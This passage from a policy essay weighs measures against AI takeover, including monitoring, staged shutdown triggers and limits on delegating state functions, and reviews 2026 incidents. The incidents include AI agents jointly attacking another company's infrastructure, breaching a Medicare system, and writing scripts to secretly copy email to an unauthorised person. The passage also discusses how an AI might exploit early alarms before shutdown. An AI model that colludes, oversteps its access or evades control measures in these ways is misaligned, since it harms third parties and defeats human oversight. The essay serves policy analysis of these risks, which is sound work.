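Since nobody knows which kind of takeover to expect, the best measures would be useful in all of them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach to national security in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options open as possible.

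| Measure | Quick takeover | Mixed takeover | Slow takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent monitoring and compulsory reports | Helps only if alarms reach people who can act within hours | Gives people a chance to see that small failures are connected | Has to measure dependence on AI as well as accidents |
| Agreed triggers for a pause | Save time when there is least of it | Make it harder to explain away each warning | Could include the loss of essential human skills |
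| Tested shutdown capacity | Vital before the AI spreads | Works while services can still run without AI | Gets weaker as dependence grows |
| Limits on delegating state functions | Leave an escaped AI less to seize | Delay the time when a seizure could succeed | Keep people able to change course |
| International channels | Spread a warning quickly and prevent mistaken retaliation | Help rivals to pause together | Help countries keep limits without falling behind |

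Monitoring needs to cover more than dangerous abilities. According to Chin, leading AI companies typically base their tests on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control isn't on that list. For harms that come from many systems interacting, Chin suggests that regulators look at how the systems depend on each other. A ministry could, for instance, report each year how many of its decisions a human official can still explain, and how long it could keep working if its AI failed.

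Compulsory reporting would help speed up detection, because a company often has the evidence first. Somani and colleagues also want governments to protect employees who raise concerns and to track large amounts of computing power. In the Medicare case, reporting would have saved weeks, but only after OpenAI had found the breach, so it can't replace better monitoring.

Most alarms that trigger a pause will be false. Suppose a country has 1,000 serious computer failures a year, and 1 percent of them falsely set off its AI alarm. Suppose too that a real takeover attempt happens once in 20 years and has a 90 percent chance of setting off the alarm. There would be about ten false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 220 would be real. If every alarm shut down all the AI in the country, people would soon disconnect the alarm.

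A series of steps would work better. The first alarm could cut one model off from the internet for a day, which would do little harm if the alarm is false. Evidence that several copies were working together could trigger a shutdown of all copies of that model, and signs of an attack on essential services could lead to a wider shutdown. The steps would have to be quick enough that an AI couldn't take the milder early ones as a warning and act before the later ones.

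False alarms are already a problem. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible, although he was 98 percent certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug.

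Limiting what is delegated to AI and keeping the ability to shut it down support each other. If staff regularly practise running hospitals, benefit payments and the army without AI, a government can order a data centre to close with much less disruption. This would matter both within hours in a quick takeover and after twenty years in a slow one.

International channels are probably the hardest to build during a crisis. A country that wants another to switch off a data centre has to send evidence to someone who will believe it. The two governments would need to agree in advance on who will receive a warning, what evidence they will share and how to verify a shutdown. The Medicare warning sat unread for almost 36 hours because it went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

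Compulsory reporting, tested shutdowns and practice at running essential services without AI seem the most useful measures. They don't depend on correctly predicting how a takeover would happen, and they would also help with hackers, software faults and power cuts. Agreed triggers are nearly as useful, but a badly designed one could do a lot of damage. Long-term limits on delegation matter most if the takeover is slow, and they are also the measures that competition between countries is most likely to weaken.

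### Were the 2026 incidents warning shots?

AND Magazine reports that OpenAI called the July attack "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined in the attack. People could see that AI systems would break rules, cooperate and damage another company without a human telling them to.

There is good evidence that the warning had an effect. Within days, executives at other AI companies were demanding more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI then reviewed its old records and found more incidents, including the Medicare breach. In September it disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). By October it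 was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search. Kwon said the share of its computing power devoted to making models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

Governments responded too. Australia set up a task force and a rapid review, considered making companies report AI-related security incidents, and planned a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged Congress to investigate failures across the whole system and use the results to write meaningful regulation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. No court has tested the claims, which include at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out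 for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

However, OpenAI had its own small warnings before the attack, in May, June and early July, and they didn't prevent the larger failure. Each looked like a technical fault that staff could fix without stopping the work for long. This resembles Christiano's fear that people would learn to deal with small failures one at a time and miss what they had in common.

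The July attack is also easy to dismiss as an accident in a test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it described the attack as an outlier resulting from a rare combination of events. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Someone could reasonably conclude that companies need better test environments, without becoming any more worried about a takeover.

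Public concern hasn't yet produced much binding law either. A warning had a good chance of working in Australia, where 44 percent of people already saw AI as a risk in August, before they had heard about the Medicare breach, and only 17 percent saw it as an opportunity. Yet the country's planned law is still at least months away. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that significant losses of control were already happening. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* adds that AI companies often call for slower development but never seem to follow through. OpenAI has paused twice, so that claim is too sweeping, but both pauses were temporary and voluntary.

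So far the incidents have been much better warnings about testing and reporting than about takeover. They have made OpenAI faster at noticing and disclosing its agents' misbehaviour. On 18 November, it disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone with no right to see it. The disclosure came within a few weeks, compared with nearly three months for the Medicare incident. OpenAI was still unsure why the agent had written the scripts.
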